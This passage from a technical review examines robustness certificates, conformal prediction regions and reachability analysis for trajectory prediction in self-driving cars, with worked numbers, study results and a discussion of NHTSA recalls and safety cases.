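The theorem also requires the same clusters for every track in the perturbation set, but the software builds them from the observed track. If a disturbance changes the track, a vehicle that recomputes the clusters would use different boxes, and the certificate wouldn't cover its new output. Choosing sigma separately for each image invalidates classifier certificates for the same reason. The limits on the shares remain valid as long as the planner treats the boxes as fixed regions. They then apply to the base model's predictions from noisy copies of the exact track, if that track is within the radius.

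### What a vehicle can compute

On the road, the true future is unknown, which rules out both versions of TrajRS and label robustness in TrajPAC.

| Certificate | Needs the true path | What a planner gets while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Median bounds on one prediction | No | One box per step, which can span several futures or hide one |
| Median bounds on each numbered future | Only to pick the best | A set of boxes per step, useful if the numbering is stable |
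| TrajRS, both versions | Yes | Nothing |
| TrajPAC, label robustness | Yes | Nothing |
| TrajPAC, pure robustness | No | "Yes", "no" or "unknown", but minutes or hours too late |
| Limits on the share of each cluster | No | Fixed boxes, with a lowest and highest share for each |

The method of Bahari and colleagues calculates bounds for every predicted future, and only its published score depends on the best one. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to criticise it for certifying only the best future. A planner should use the whole set of futures, because the correct one isn't known in advance. The set may cover much more ground than the average box size of 0.64 metres suggests, because that average includes only the futures chosen using the true path.

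The TrajRS theorem could also be used on the road if the software checked whether at least one of the 20 futures enters the vehicle's lane, instead of whether one is close to the true path. This check needs only the predictions and a map. If the model predicts such a future for 950 of 1,000 noisy copies of the tracks, at a sigma of 0.2 metres, the verdict "she may enter the lane" holds for every change to the tracks of up to about 0.29 metres, with 99.9% confidence. This rules out losing the dangerous future, which pure robustness allows, but it can't help if the model never predicted that future.

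## Guaranteeing that the true path is covered

Certified bounds limit how far a prediction can move, but a planner needs a region that contains the pedestrian's actual position. Two families of methods provide such a region. Conformal prediction sets the region's size from a predictor's errors on earlier cases. Reachability analysis needs no learned predictor and calculates every position a road user could reach within limits on speed and acceleration.

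### From past errors to a region

Suppose engineers want a region with a 90% chance of containing a pedestrian's position 4.8 seconds from now. Conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 recorded cases that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Run the predictor on each case and measure the distance between the predicted and true final positions.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 2.5 metres.
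4. Draw a circle of that radius around each new prediction.

The new case brings the number of errors to 100. If it is no different in kind from the recorded cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and the circle then contains the true position. This argument works for any predictor, because a worse one simply gets a larger circle. With $n$ recorded cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the radius is the $k$-th smallest error, where

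$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there isn't enough data for a finite radius. Coverage of 99.9% takes at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest error among them.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of recorded cases as well as over new pedestrians. For a particular set of 99 cases, the real coverage can be higher or lower, and about one set in twenty gives less than 85%. With 999 cases, about one set in twenty gives less than 88%.

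A planner needs all twelve positions to be covered at once. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the permitted miss rate equally among the steps. For 95% coverage of the whole path, each of the twelve steps may miss only 0.42% of the time, which requires at least 239 recorded cases. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead records only the largest error along each path. Nineteen cases are enough for this method, but every step gets the same radius, which is larger than necessary for the early steps, where predictions are most accurate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, conformal calibration brought coverage close to the 95% target, and the uncertainty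 regions started compact and grew with the horizon.

### Coverage compared with stability

A predictor can do well on one of these properties and badly on the other. The program that returns the same coordinates for everyone has certified bounds of zero width, but its conformal circle would have to span most of the scene. Trajectron++, by contrast, had small errors on unaltered roundabout tracks, so a region based on those errors would be small, but under attack it would usually miss the vehicle.

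| | Certified bounds | Conformal region |
|---|---|---|
| What stays inside | The smoothed prediction, for every track in the perturbation set | The true position, in a chosen share of cases |
| What the calculation needs | The model and the observed track | Recorded cases with known outcomes |
| Where the guarantee applies | To each input separately | On average over cases |
| Main threat to the guarantee | Too little allowance for sampling error | New cases that differ from the recorded ones |

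### What average coverage hides

Suppose that 95 of every 100 pedestrians at a kerb wait and five step out, and that the predictor always expects them to wait. A region around the kerb that contains 90 of those who wait has 90% coverage, even if it misses all five who step out, the ones the car could hit.

If the target is raised to 99%, the region must include at least four of the five who cross. If they end up 5 metres into the road and the same size of circle is used for everyone standing at a kerb, its radius must be about 5 metres, and the car can hardly pass any of them.

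Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that their conformal method's guarantee is an average and doesn't hold for any particular input, class or subgroup. Calibrating each group separately gives every group its own guarantee, as long as the software can recognise the group in advance. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does this for vehicles in different driving scenarios. Engineers could likewise calibrate separately for pedestrians who face the road, but not for those about to step out unexpectedly, because the software can't yet identify them. Separate calibration also needs more data, and 99.9% coverage in each of three groups takes at least 2,997 recorded cases in total.

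### Planning around the regions

Lindemann and colleagues built a planner that keeps the car outside every conformal circle by a safety distance. At each time step, the planner predicts the pedestrians' paths, chooses the best path that satisfies

$$\lVert x_\tau-\hat y_\tau\rVert \ge d_{\text{safe}}+C_\tau$$

for the car's position $x_\tau$, each predicted pedestrian position $\hat y_\tau$ and the radius $C_\tau$, and carries out only the first step of that path. Then it plans again. Since the car only ever carries out first steps, the safety guarantee depends on the regions for one step ahead. It also requires the planner to find a permitted path every time.

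They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians. They used 1,000 recorded runs for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car replanned twice a second and looked five seconds ahead. The target allowed the car to come too close in up to 5% of runs, and the car did so in one of the 100 test runs.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test. Because calibration data were scarce, the researchers calculated the regions for 30 steps, although each run had 60. For each prediction distance, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run, although the largest would have been the safe choice. They also let the planner relax the safety limit when it could find no permitted path. The result is still encouraging, but it shows how the method performed in one simulated scene and doesn't confirm the guarantee.

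In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians and 20 steps, the regions contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%, compared with a target of 95%. Dividing the permitted misses among the steps is cautious because a prediction that is wrong at one step is usually wrong at the next. Replanning recovered some of the lost efficiency, reducing the average penalty for the robot's path, which increased with speed, from 414 to 367.

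A planner can also use different predictors for different road users. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) calibrates a separate radius for each predictor, using the cases assigned to that predictor.

### When the new cases are different

The ranking argument requires the recorded and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this. Overlapping sections of one pedestrian's walk are not independent, so they shouldn't count as separate cases. Lindemann and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a complete run, with all its pedestrians, as one case.

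A move to another city can break the assumption. If 20% of pedestrians at the kerb step out unexpectedly there, instead of 5%, coverage in the earlier example falls from 90% to 76%. Some changes do little harm. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average coverage of 90.9%, against a target of 90%, in leave-one-out tests on five pedestrian scenes, though coverage in one scene could be much lower than the average.

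The car can also change how people behave. Lindemann and colleagues assume that it doesn't, which they consider approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. But a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so prediction errors recorded around a slow car are a poor guide to the errors around a fast one. Enlarging the region changes the car's plan, which changes what pedestrians do, which in turn changes how large the region needs to be.

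Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that plan around each other. With two vehicles and a permitted miss rate of 15%, a single calibration produced regions that missed 0.3% of positions. The regions were so large that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and 90.5% of runs succeeded. When three vehicles all used conformal regions, the regions from a single calibration missed 40.4% of positions, although the target was 10%. Ignoring how other road users react can therefore make the regions too large or too small.

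Binny and Dixit then retrained the predictor and recalibrated the regions in four rounds, each time with data from vehicles that used the latest regions. The miss rates were 4.1% with two vehicles and 7.1% with three, and 97% of runs succeeded in both cases. Recalibration without retraining was less reliable. With three vehicles the miss rate was 11%, and the regions started to change again when they continued the process.

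During such rounds, the car drives with regions that don't yet fit its new behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for this. They start with a radius known to be safe and measure the radius $q$ that the current plan actually needs. The next radius is

$$r_{\text{new}} = q+\beta\,\lVert \text{change in the car's plan}\rVert ,$$

where $\beta$ limits how strongly a pedestrian's path can respond to the car's controls. The new plan depends on the new radius, so they use a second limit on how strongly the plan responds to the radius. If $\kappa$ is the product of the two limits and $q$ is smaller than the current radius $r$, the solution is $(q+\kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. With a current radius of 2 metres, a measured value of 0.5 and a $\kappa$ of 0.25, the next radius is 0.8 metres.

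In the simulation, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor did not model this reaction. The radius settled at about 0.78 simulation length units, and coverage was at its 90% target. A radius of 0.54, calibrated once and never corrected, had coverage close to zero. Recalibration without the margin also had coverage near zero in the early rounds, and it recovered only when the car's plan stopped changing.

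The weak point is $\kappa$, because nobody knows exactly how strongly real pedestrians react to a car. Engineers would have to estimate it, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the guarantee. The simulation also repeated the same encounter 1,000 times per round, which isn't possible on a street.

### Regions with more than one part

A single circle, like a single box, is a poor fit for a pedestrian who may either cross or wait. In a test on simulated data with two peaks, *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) found that two conformal methods drew one connected region that included the space between the peaks. Conformal regions can also consist of several pieces. For example, the software can measure each recorded error from the nearest predicted future, then draw a shape around each predicted future in a new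 case.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* compared the two designs on pedestrian paths with 12 positions, at about 90% coverage. On three open-walkway scenes, the volume of the separate regions was $10^{6.5}$ to $10^{9.5}$ times smaller than that of a single box. Because the volume has 24 dimensions, these factors correspond to sides only 1.9 to 2.5 times shorter, which is still a useful gain for a planner. The advantage was much smaller on a fourth scene, and on the fifth, another method that uses several regions did better.

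Engineers usually fit more complicated shapes on some of the cases and set their size on the rest, because the ranking argument doesn't apply directly if the same cases are used for both. This leaves fewer cases for setting the size. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied errors that formed three clusters at longer horizons. Unions of ellipsoids around the clusters were substantially smaller than single shapes. But when only a quarter of the cases remained for setting the size, coverage varied more from one calibration set to another, so average coverage had to be higher to give the same confidence.

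### Coverage under perturbation

The conformal guarantee still holds under ordinary tracking errors if the recorded tracks contain the same errors, because the past prediction errors already include their effect. It fails under an attack or when the sensor is worse than the one used for the recordings. The remedy is to combine the conformal radius with certified bounds.

Suppose engineers calibrate a smoothed predictor on accurate tracks and obtain a radius $q$ such that the true position lies within $q$ of the prediction with 90% probability. If the observed track on the road is wrong by no more than the certified radius, the certified box contains the prediction from the accurate track. A region that extends $q$ beyond the box on all sides therefore contains the true position with at least 90% probability, apart from the small chance that the box is wrong.

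With a $q$ of 2.5 metres, the original circle covers 20 square metres. If the final box that Bahari and colleagues report for EqMotion is square, its sides are about 1.4 metres, and it would enlarge the region to 36 square metres. A full allowance for sampling error requires sides of 2.8 metres, which would enlarge the region to 55 square metres.

Adding the margin during calibration avoids the extra computation while driving. For each recorded case, engineers calculate an upper limit on the prediction error under any allowed perturbation, then take the 90th smallest of 99 such limits. For a final position, the limit is the certified final displacement error (FDE) that Bahari and colleagues calculate, provided their boxes allow for sampling error. A circle around the observed prediction, with the selected limit as its radius, has 90% coverage for every perturbation within the certified radius.

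*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tests both versions with deterministic bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN instead of random sampling. For image classifiers, the conformal region is a set of classes. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a coverage target of 90%, under attacks of L2 length 0.03. The smoothing method is an earlier one by Yan and colleagues.

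| Method | Coverage under attack | Average number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.7 |
| Margin added to each new prediction | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| Margin added during calibration | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Smoothing, with sampling error included | 100% | 10.0 |

Smoothing returned all ten classes every time, so the output always included the correct class but did nothing to narrow the options. An extra step that transforms the scores reduced the average to 8.4 classes. Gendler and colleagues proposed the original smoothing method in 2021, but their formal guarantee did not account for the error from estimating scores with a finite number of noisy copies.

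The verified methods also produced sets more than two and a half times as large in this test, although the attack lowered ordinary coverage by only about two percentage points. A stronger attack might lower it further, but the robust sets' coverage near 99% suggests that much of their margin was unnecessary.

The comparison is more favourable for numerical outputs. In a simulated game in which agents try to reach a landmark and avoid an opponent, Jeary and colleagues predicted an interval for the total reward. When every input could change by up to 0.04, ordinary coverage fell to 74.5%. The robust versions achieved 98.5% and 96.6% coverage, with intervals 74% and 64% longer. For changes of up to 0.01, the calibration version reached 91.0% with intervals only 11% longer. None of these studies reports the same test on pedestrian positions.

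*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023) keeps prediction sets smaller by guaranteeing coverage under most perturbations instead of all of them. This is reasonable for random sensor errors with a known distribution, but like TrajPAC's guarantee, it offers little protection against an attacker.

### Bounding every possible motion

Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed set-based prediction, which applies reachability analysis to traffic. Their software, SPOT, starts from a road user's measured position and speed, with an allowance for measurement error. For each future time, it calculates a region that contains every position the person or vehicle could reach by then. The calculation uses no training data, so the region includes the path of a pedestrian who crosses even if pedestrians rarely do so.

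Suppose a pedestrian is standing still, her measured position is wrong by at most 0.1 metres, and she can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in any direction to a top speed of 3 m/s. She reaches top speed after one second. Her reachable set is a circle with the radius

$$r(t)=\begin{cases}0.1+1.5\,t^2 & \text{for } t\le 1\\ 1.6+3\,(t-1) & \text{for } t>1.\end{cases}$$

| Time ahead | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
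| 0.4 s | 0.34 m | 0.4 m² |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 8 m² |
| 2 s | 4.6 m | 66 m² |
| 4.8 s | 13.0 m | 531 m² |

After 4.8 seconds, the set covers the full width of an ordinary two-lane street. A car that treated the whole set as occupied would often have no path, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call planning against all permissible motions overly conservative.

Assuming that road users follow traffic rules makes the predicted sets smaller. For example, the software can assume that pedestrians stay off the road where they aren't allowed to cross, and drop the assumption for anyone it detects breaking the rule. This makes normal driving possible, but the sets again miss the rare dangerous case, because a pedestrian who illegally steps onto the road is outside the predicted set until the software detects the violation.

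The main response to the criticism that this approach is too cautious is that the software recalculates the sets many times a second. If the pedestrian is still at the kerb 0.1 seconds later, her set starts again as a circle with a radius of 0.1 metres. The car doesn't have to avoid the whole 4.8-second set, as long as it can always stop or get past before she could be in its way.

How much this helps depends on speed. Suppose the car will pass 1 metre from the pedestrian, brakes at 8 m/s² and gets a new set every 0.1 seconds. She needs at least 0.77 seconds to step in front of it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 10.8 metres in that time but needs 13.4 metres to react and stop. If she is between 10.8 and 13.4 metres ahead, the car can neither stop in time nor be sure of passing first. This range disappears only when the speed falls to about 39 km/h, so the car has to slow down or leave more room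 despite the frequent updates.

The highest safe speed depends just as much on the limits assumed for the pedestrian's motion. If she can accelerate at 4.5 m/s² instead of 3, it falls to about 31 km/h. Reachability analysis doesn't rely on a learned model, but its guarantee holds only if pedestrians stay within the chosen limits, and it can't protect a pedestrian whom the sensors haven't detected.

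## Using certified outputs in a driving system

A self-driving car's software usually runs in stages. A detector finds road users in camera images and lidar (laser) scans, and a tracker links the detections into tracks. A predictor extends the tracks into the future, and a planner chooses the car's path. Researchers have certified several of these stages separately. But the certificates for two consecutive stages can be combined only if the errors allowed by the first fall within the second's perturbation set.

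### From sensor data to boxes

A traffic-sign classifier often receives a small crop that a detector has cut out of the camera image, so its input depends on another network. Suppose the detector places a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale crop one pixel too far to the left. A black-and-white edge that runs the full height of the crop then switches 32 pixels between black and white, which is an L2 distance of 5.7. The certified radii for photographs in earlier sections were mostly 2 or less, too small to cover this shift. An engineer can instead certify the classifier on every crop the detector might produce. If each side of the crop can be off by up to 2 pixels in either direction, there are 625 possible crops.

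Detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they return a list of boxes that can change in length and order. Chiang and colleagues faced this problem when they applied median smoothing to detectors in 2020. If noise hides the leftmost of three pedestrians in some noisy copies of the image, the second pedestrian moves to the top of the list in those copies, and the median mixes the positions of two people. Sorting the boxes by location and grouping them by class and image region reduced such mix-ups and raised the certified average precision from 1.2% to 4.2%.

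When an object is missing from a noisy copy, the software sets its coordinates to an infinite value. With a sigma of 0.25 and a radius of 0.36, the upper bound is the 92.5% quantile, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses on more than 7.5% of the copies gets no certificate. Allowing for sampling error lowers this limit to about 5%. Spread evenly over a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, the radius allows each colour value to change by only a tenth of one brightness level. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified precision is far below what real applications need.

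*LipSSD* (2026) reports that formal verification of detectors can't yet handle large models and datasets. Its own method limits the Lipschitz constant of parts of a detector to make the detector harder to fool, but offers no certificates. The small detection benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses a weak property, which requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object with enough confidence. A planner needs this, but it gives little information about where the object is.

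In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certified detectors that combine a camera with lidar against physical changes in the scene. The vehicle ahead either turns by up to 30 degrees either way or varies in distance between 10 and 15 metres. They divided the rotation range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees, rendered the scene in the CARLA simulator at each step and ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of each rendering. Median smoothing then only has to cover the small differences between neighbouring steps.

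Noise on the two sensors can have different strengths. If the camera image changes by at most $M_x$ between steps and the lidar scan by at most $M_p$, the ratio that sets the quantiles is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{M_x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{M_p}{\sigma_p}\right)^2},$$

which replaces the usual $R/\sigma$. A change of half a sigma in each sensor gives a ratio of 0.71, so the bounds are the 24% and 76% quantiles.

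The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes certified for each full range, at 95% confidence. "Detected" means the detector reports the vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.8. "Located" means the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by their combined volume (the IoU), is at least 0.5. Without perturbations, all four detectors scored 100% on both measures.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned by up to 30°: detected | Located | 10 to 15 m away: detected | Located |
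|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

FocalsConv always detects the turned vehicle but may put it in the wrong place. Attacks on the original detector pushed the IoU below 0.5 in every scene, so this result isn't just due to a loose bound. CLOCs has the best balance between detection and location. But a predictor needs both in the same scene, and the separate percentages for CLOCs under rotation only show that between 3% and 50% of scenes meet both conditions.

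These certificates assume that the sensor data change most at the ends of each small step, which Huang and colleagues checked empirically but did not prove. Calculating the certificates also requires a simulator and the true box, so engineers can do it before release but not while the car is on the road.

### Why certificates don't add up

Suppose a pedestrian detector had a certificate like the one for CLOCs, with an IoU of at least 0.5 in every frame. (Huang and colleagues tested only the vehicle ahead.) Take a pedestrian whose true box is 60 centimetres wide and deep, and assume that the predicted box has the right size. If it is displaced sideways by $d$ metres, its IoU is

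$$\frac{0.6-d}{0.6+d},$$

which stays at or above 0.5 up to a displacement of 20 centimetres. If the predicted box may also be too large, its centre can be up to 30 centimetres off.

The pedestrian predictor that Bahari and colleagues certified takes nine positions as input. An error of 20 centimetres in each gives a total L2 error of $0.2\sqrt9=0.6$ metres, six times the certified radius of 0.1 metres. The certificate therefore doesn't apply, even though every detection met its specification. To stay within the radius, each position can be off by at most 3.3 centimetres, which requires an IoU of about 0.9.

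The alternative is to enlarge the predictor's perturbation set. If the outputs on noisy copies are normally distributed, the median bounds grow in proportion to the radius. The narrowest final box reported for EqMotion would grow from 0.57 to 3.4 metres from centre to corner. If the box were square, its sides would be 4.8 metres long, more than the width of a traffic lane. One hundred noisy copies would also be too few to support the larger radius at any sigma in the study.

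Part of this problem comes from how the certificate describes the error. As in the straight-line example, a predictor amplifies errors that differ from frame to frame much more than it amplifies a shift shared by all nine positions. Engineers could bound the shared shift and the remaining jitter separately, but a detector certificate that treats each frame alone does not limit the jitter to less than the full 20 centimetres.

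The tracker can break the chain of guarantees completely by swapping two pedestrians' identities. Suppose it assigns each detection to the nearest expected position. If detections can be wrong by up to $e$ and expected positions by up to $m$, a swap is impossible as long as the pedestrians are more than $2(e+m)$ apart. With both errors at 20 centimetres, that distance is 80 centimetres, so two friends walking 60 centimetres apart could be swapped. With both at 3.3 centimetres, it falls to about 13 centimetres. Keeping pedestrians apart doesn't protect against missed detections, which leave the predictor with an incomplete track or none at all.

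The chances of error add up too. If nine detection certificates each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 45%.

Smoothing the whole chain at once avoids these gaps in principle. The software adds noise to the sensor data, runs the detector, tracker and predictor on every copy, and takes the medians of the predicted positions. Swaps and missed detections then appear in the outputs like any other error. This requires a lot of computation, since 2,000 copies of nine camera frames mean 18,000 detector runs for one new track. The radius also again limits changes to pixel values rather than changes measured in metres.

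### What a planner can do with a certified box

If the perturbation set covers the tracker's errors, the planner can treat each certified box as occupied at its time step. It still has to add the width of the pedestrian's body and a margin, such as a conformal radius, for predictions that are stable but wrong.

A small box should never make the car less careful than it would be without a certificate. Slowing down when a box reaches into the car's path is safer, but the car would then slow down for nearly everyone waiting at a kerb, although most of them have no intention of stepping out. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side. If EqMotion's average final box is centred on a pedestrian at the kerb, it extends 70 centimetres into the road, and adding 30 centimetres for half the pedestrian's body brings it into the car's path. With the full allowance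 for sampling error, the box alone extends 1.4 metres.

How much this matters depends on how the car responds. Driving 50 metres at 39 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes one second longer, which seems reasonable near pedestrians. Stopping causes a much longer delay and surprises the driver behind, so needless hard braking is also a safety problem. Schumann and colleagues note that early automated vehicles were often too cautious, and that this created risks such as other drivers running into them from behind.

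The planner also needs a rule for when it has no usable certificate, such as when the box is too wide or the track is incomplete. A sensible fallback is to replace the prediction with the region the pedestrian could physically reach and choose a speed at which the car can always stop or get past in time. In the worked example on reachability, that speed was about 39 km/h for a car passing 1 metre from the pedestrian.

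Even rare failures would trigger this fallback often. With ten pedestrians in view and a new prediction for each every 0.4 seconds, the software needs 25 certificates per second. If 1% are missing, the planner gets a fallback signal every 4 seconds. Waiting for two missing certificates in a row would reduce this to one every 400 seconds if the failures were independent, but the real reduction would be smaller because successive tracks share eight of their nine positions. A car at 50 km/h also travels 5.6 metres during the 0.4-second wait, so waiting makes sense when the pedestrian is far away but not when she is close to the car's path. An attacker may also be able to trigger the fallback, just as an attack can make a smoothed classifier abstain.

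The only driving-related test in the pedestrian study doesn't use the boxes. Bahari and colleagues simulated a robot that has to cross a crowd. They trained its control policy for 200 rounds to imitate an expert policy in 5,000 recorded episodes. At each step, the robot predicts how the people around it will interact, then chooses its next move.

| Positions the robot receives | Collisions | Average reward |
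|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13.1% | 0.272 |
| With noise of size 0.2 | 21.0% | 0.230 |
| With the same noise, after the denoiser | 15.1% | 0.263 |

The diffusion denoiser removed three quarters of the extra collisions, but this result doesn't show whether the certificate helps. A test of the certificate could give one planner the certified boxes and another a fixed margin of the same average size. If the first planner didn't have fewer collisions or shorter delays, there would be little reason to do the extra computation.

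### Would a certificate have prevented known failures?

Recalls filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, show how prediction has failed in real driverless cars. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated city bus, which bends in the middle, in San Francisco (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*). Nobody was injured. Cruise said its software had inaccurately predicted the movement of the bus, and recalled the software in 300 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2023).

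The software had predicted the position of the bus from its front section, which the car could no longer see, according to The Drive's *Cruise Recalls All of Its Autonomous Cars After Bus Crash*. Within two days, Cruise released an update that improved recognition of articulated vehicles.

Waymo's case involved a towed vehicle whose wheels were turned, so it travelled at a constant angle to the vehicle pulling it instead of directly behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* says that Waymo's software may have predicted the motion of such a vehicle incorrectly. Waymo (2024) describes two collisions, which it reported to the Phoenix police on 11 December 2023. Waymo began installing a tested fix nine days later. The recall covered 444 units (NHTSA, 2024).

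A small-perturbation certificate would probably not have prevented either failure. A small measurement error wasn't the cause in either account. The bus had a joint that the software handled badly, and the towed vehicle moved in a direction that its orientation didn't suggest. The predictions would very likely have been wrong even with perfect measurements, so a certificate would only have confirmed that they stayed wrong under small perturbations, and a larger certified radius wouldn't have helped.

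The certificate might have helped indirectly, because if the predictions for an unfamiliar vehicle vary a lot between noisy copies of the input, the bounds widen and the planner slows down. But a model can be just as consistent on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so engineers would have to use recordings of unusual vehicles to check whether the bounds widen. Those recordings would also expose the original errors without a certificate.

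Two later Waymo recalls concern other parts of the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that yielded to a school bus but could drive on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm. This could happen if the software determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

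In both cases, the software had detected the hazard but responded badly, and certifying the predictor would not have changed the response. Formal methods might still help with the school bus, because engineers could check the planner's logic against the rule "do not move off while the lights are flashing". This would be a different kind of proof from a robustness certificate, which covers small changes in the input.

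### Networks that drive directly from images

An end-to-end driving model is a single network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a path or a steering command. Engineers can certify the output that moves the car, without having to fit a detector's certificate inside a predictor's perturbation set. But they lose the intermediate steps at which errors have a simple meaning in metres, so they have to describe fog or darkness in terms of pixels.

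Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for small steering networks in CARLA. They trained two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and the other on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units and controlled only the steering, while separate software held the speed at 32 km/h.

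To describe a disturbance, they rendered each view twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, for example. They then blended the two images:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le1 .$$

This reduces the perturbation set to a single number, $s$. CROWN computed bounds on the steering for each of 16 pieces of the range of $s$. Four pieces were too few, because in one case the bound was 7% above the tolerance.

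The tolerance comes from the width of the lane. A steering error $\Delta\delta$ held for $T$ seconds at speed $v$ moves a car with wheelbase $L$ sideways by

$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta .$$

The simulated car had 67 centimetres of room on each side. With a $T$ of 1.85 seconds, a steering error of 0.84 degrees would move the car by that distance. Ghalan and colleagues averaged the steering error over the whole lap and issued a certificate if this average stayed within 0.84 degrees, even when $s$ varied from one camera position to the next. The table compares the certificates with three laps in each condition.

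| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear conditions | Kept lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained on all four | Kept lane, certified | Kept lane, certified | Kept lane, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear conditions | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, trained on all four | Kept lane, not certified | Kept lane, not certified | Kept lane, certified |

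The certificate and the laps agree in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the calculation found a pattern of fog or darkness that varied along the road and pushed the average steering error about 20% over the tolerance. No lap could have revealed this, because the simulator applies each condition uniformly. Real fog comes in patches, so the warning may be useful.

The arterial road results make the agreement less convincing. The network trained on clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, even though its average steering error was only 69% of the tolerance in the fog and 37% in the low sun. Ghalan and colleagues withheld the certificates because the error exceeded the tolerance at intermediate strengths, and they attribute the failures to this. But the laps took place at full strength, where the error met their criterion.

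Averaging over the lap is a likely cause, because an error to the left on one bend cancels an error to the right on the next, although either could take the car out of its lane. The calculation also used only one camera position every 1.6 seconds, or about 14 metres, so a large error at a single position could last almost as long as the 1.85 seconds in the formula. Judging each lap by its worst frame rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds might be a better compromise. The bounds also don't cover what the camera would see after the car starts to drift, because every image comes from a recorded position.

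*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead trains a network to compress camera images into a short code and verifies the controller over regions of that code, including regions for motion blur and brightness changes of up to 0.2. Like the blended images, these regions are only as realistic as the model that defines them.

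Bound propagation becomes slower and looser as networks grow, so larger end-to-end models need another approach. If the model returns a path, median smoothing applies directly to the path's coordinates. The median suits this task because planning usually has a single best path. The certified radius would still cover only faint changes to the camera image, far smaller than those caused by fog. Some end-to-end models also output intermediate detections and predictions, but certifying these doesn't constrain the car if the final path also depends on other signals inside the network.

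*AD$^2$* (2026) points out that studies of single modules don't show how a perturbation spreads through the whole system and affects the driving. It tests attacks on end-to-end models while they drive and proposes a program to detect them, but the program offers no guarantee against new attacks.

Ghalan and colleagues write that operators currently rely on cycles of testing and correction and assemble the results into a safety case. They add that the automotive industry has barely begun to use formal verification for validation. They stress that their certificates can support a safety case but don't amount to approval of a vehicle for the road.

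## Checking a certificate and placing it in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer may offer a robustness certificate as part of that evidence. The assessor must first check whether the certificate holds for the software in the vehicle, which may differ from the model the developer certified.

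### The certified model and the deployed model

A certificate applies to one exact computation. For a smoothed predictor, that computation includes the base model's weights, the denoiser, sigma and the rule for combining the outputs. Developers often compress a network after training, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs faster on the vehicle's computer. The compressed network is a different function and needs its own certificate. If the car runs only the base model to save time, without the noisy copies of the input, its predictions have no certificate.

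The developer can record a cryptographic hash of every relevant file when certifying the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. If the hashes match those of the files in the vehicle, the assessor can rerun some of the certificates on the vehicle's own computer and attack the software there.

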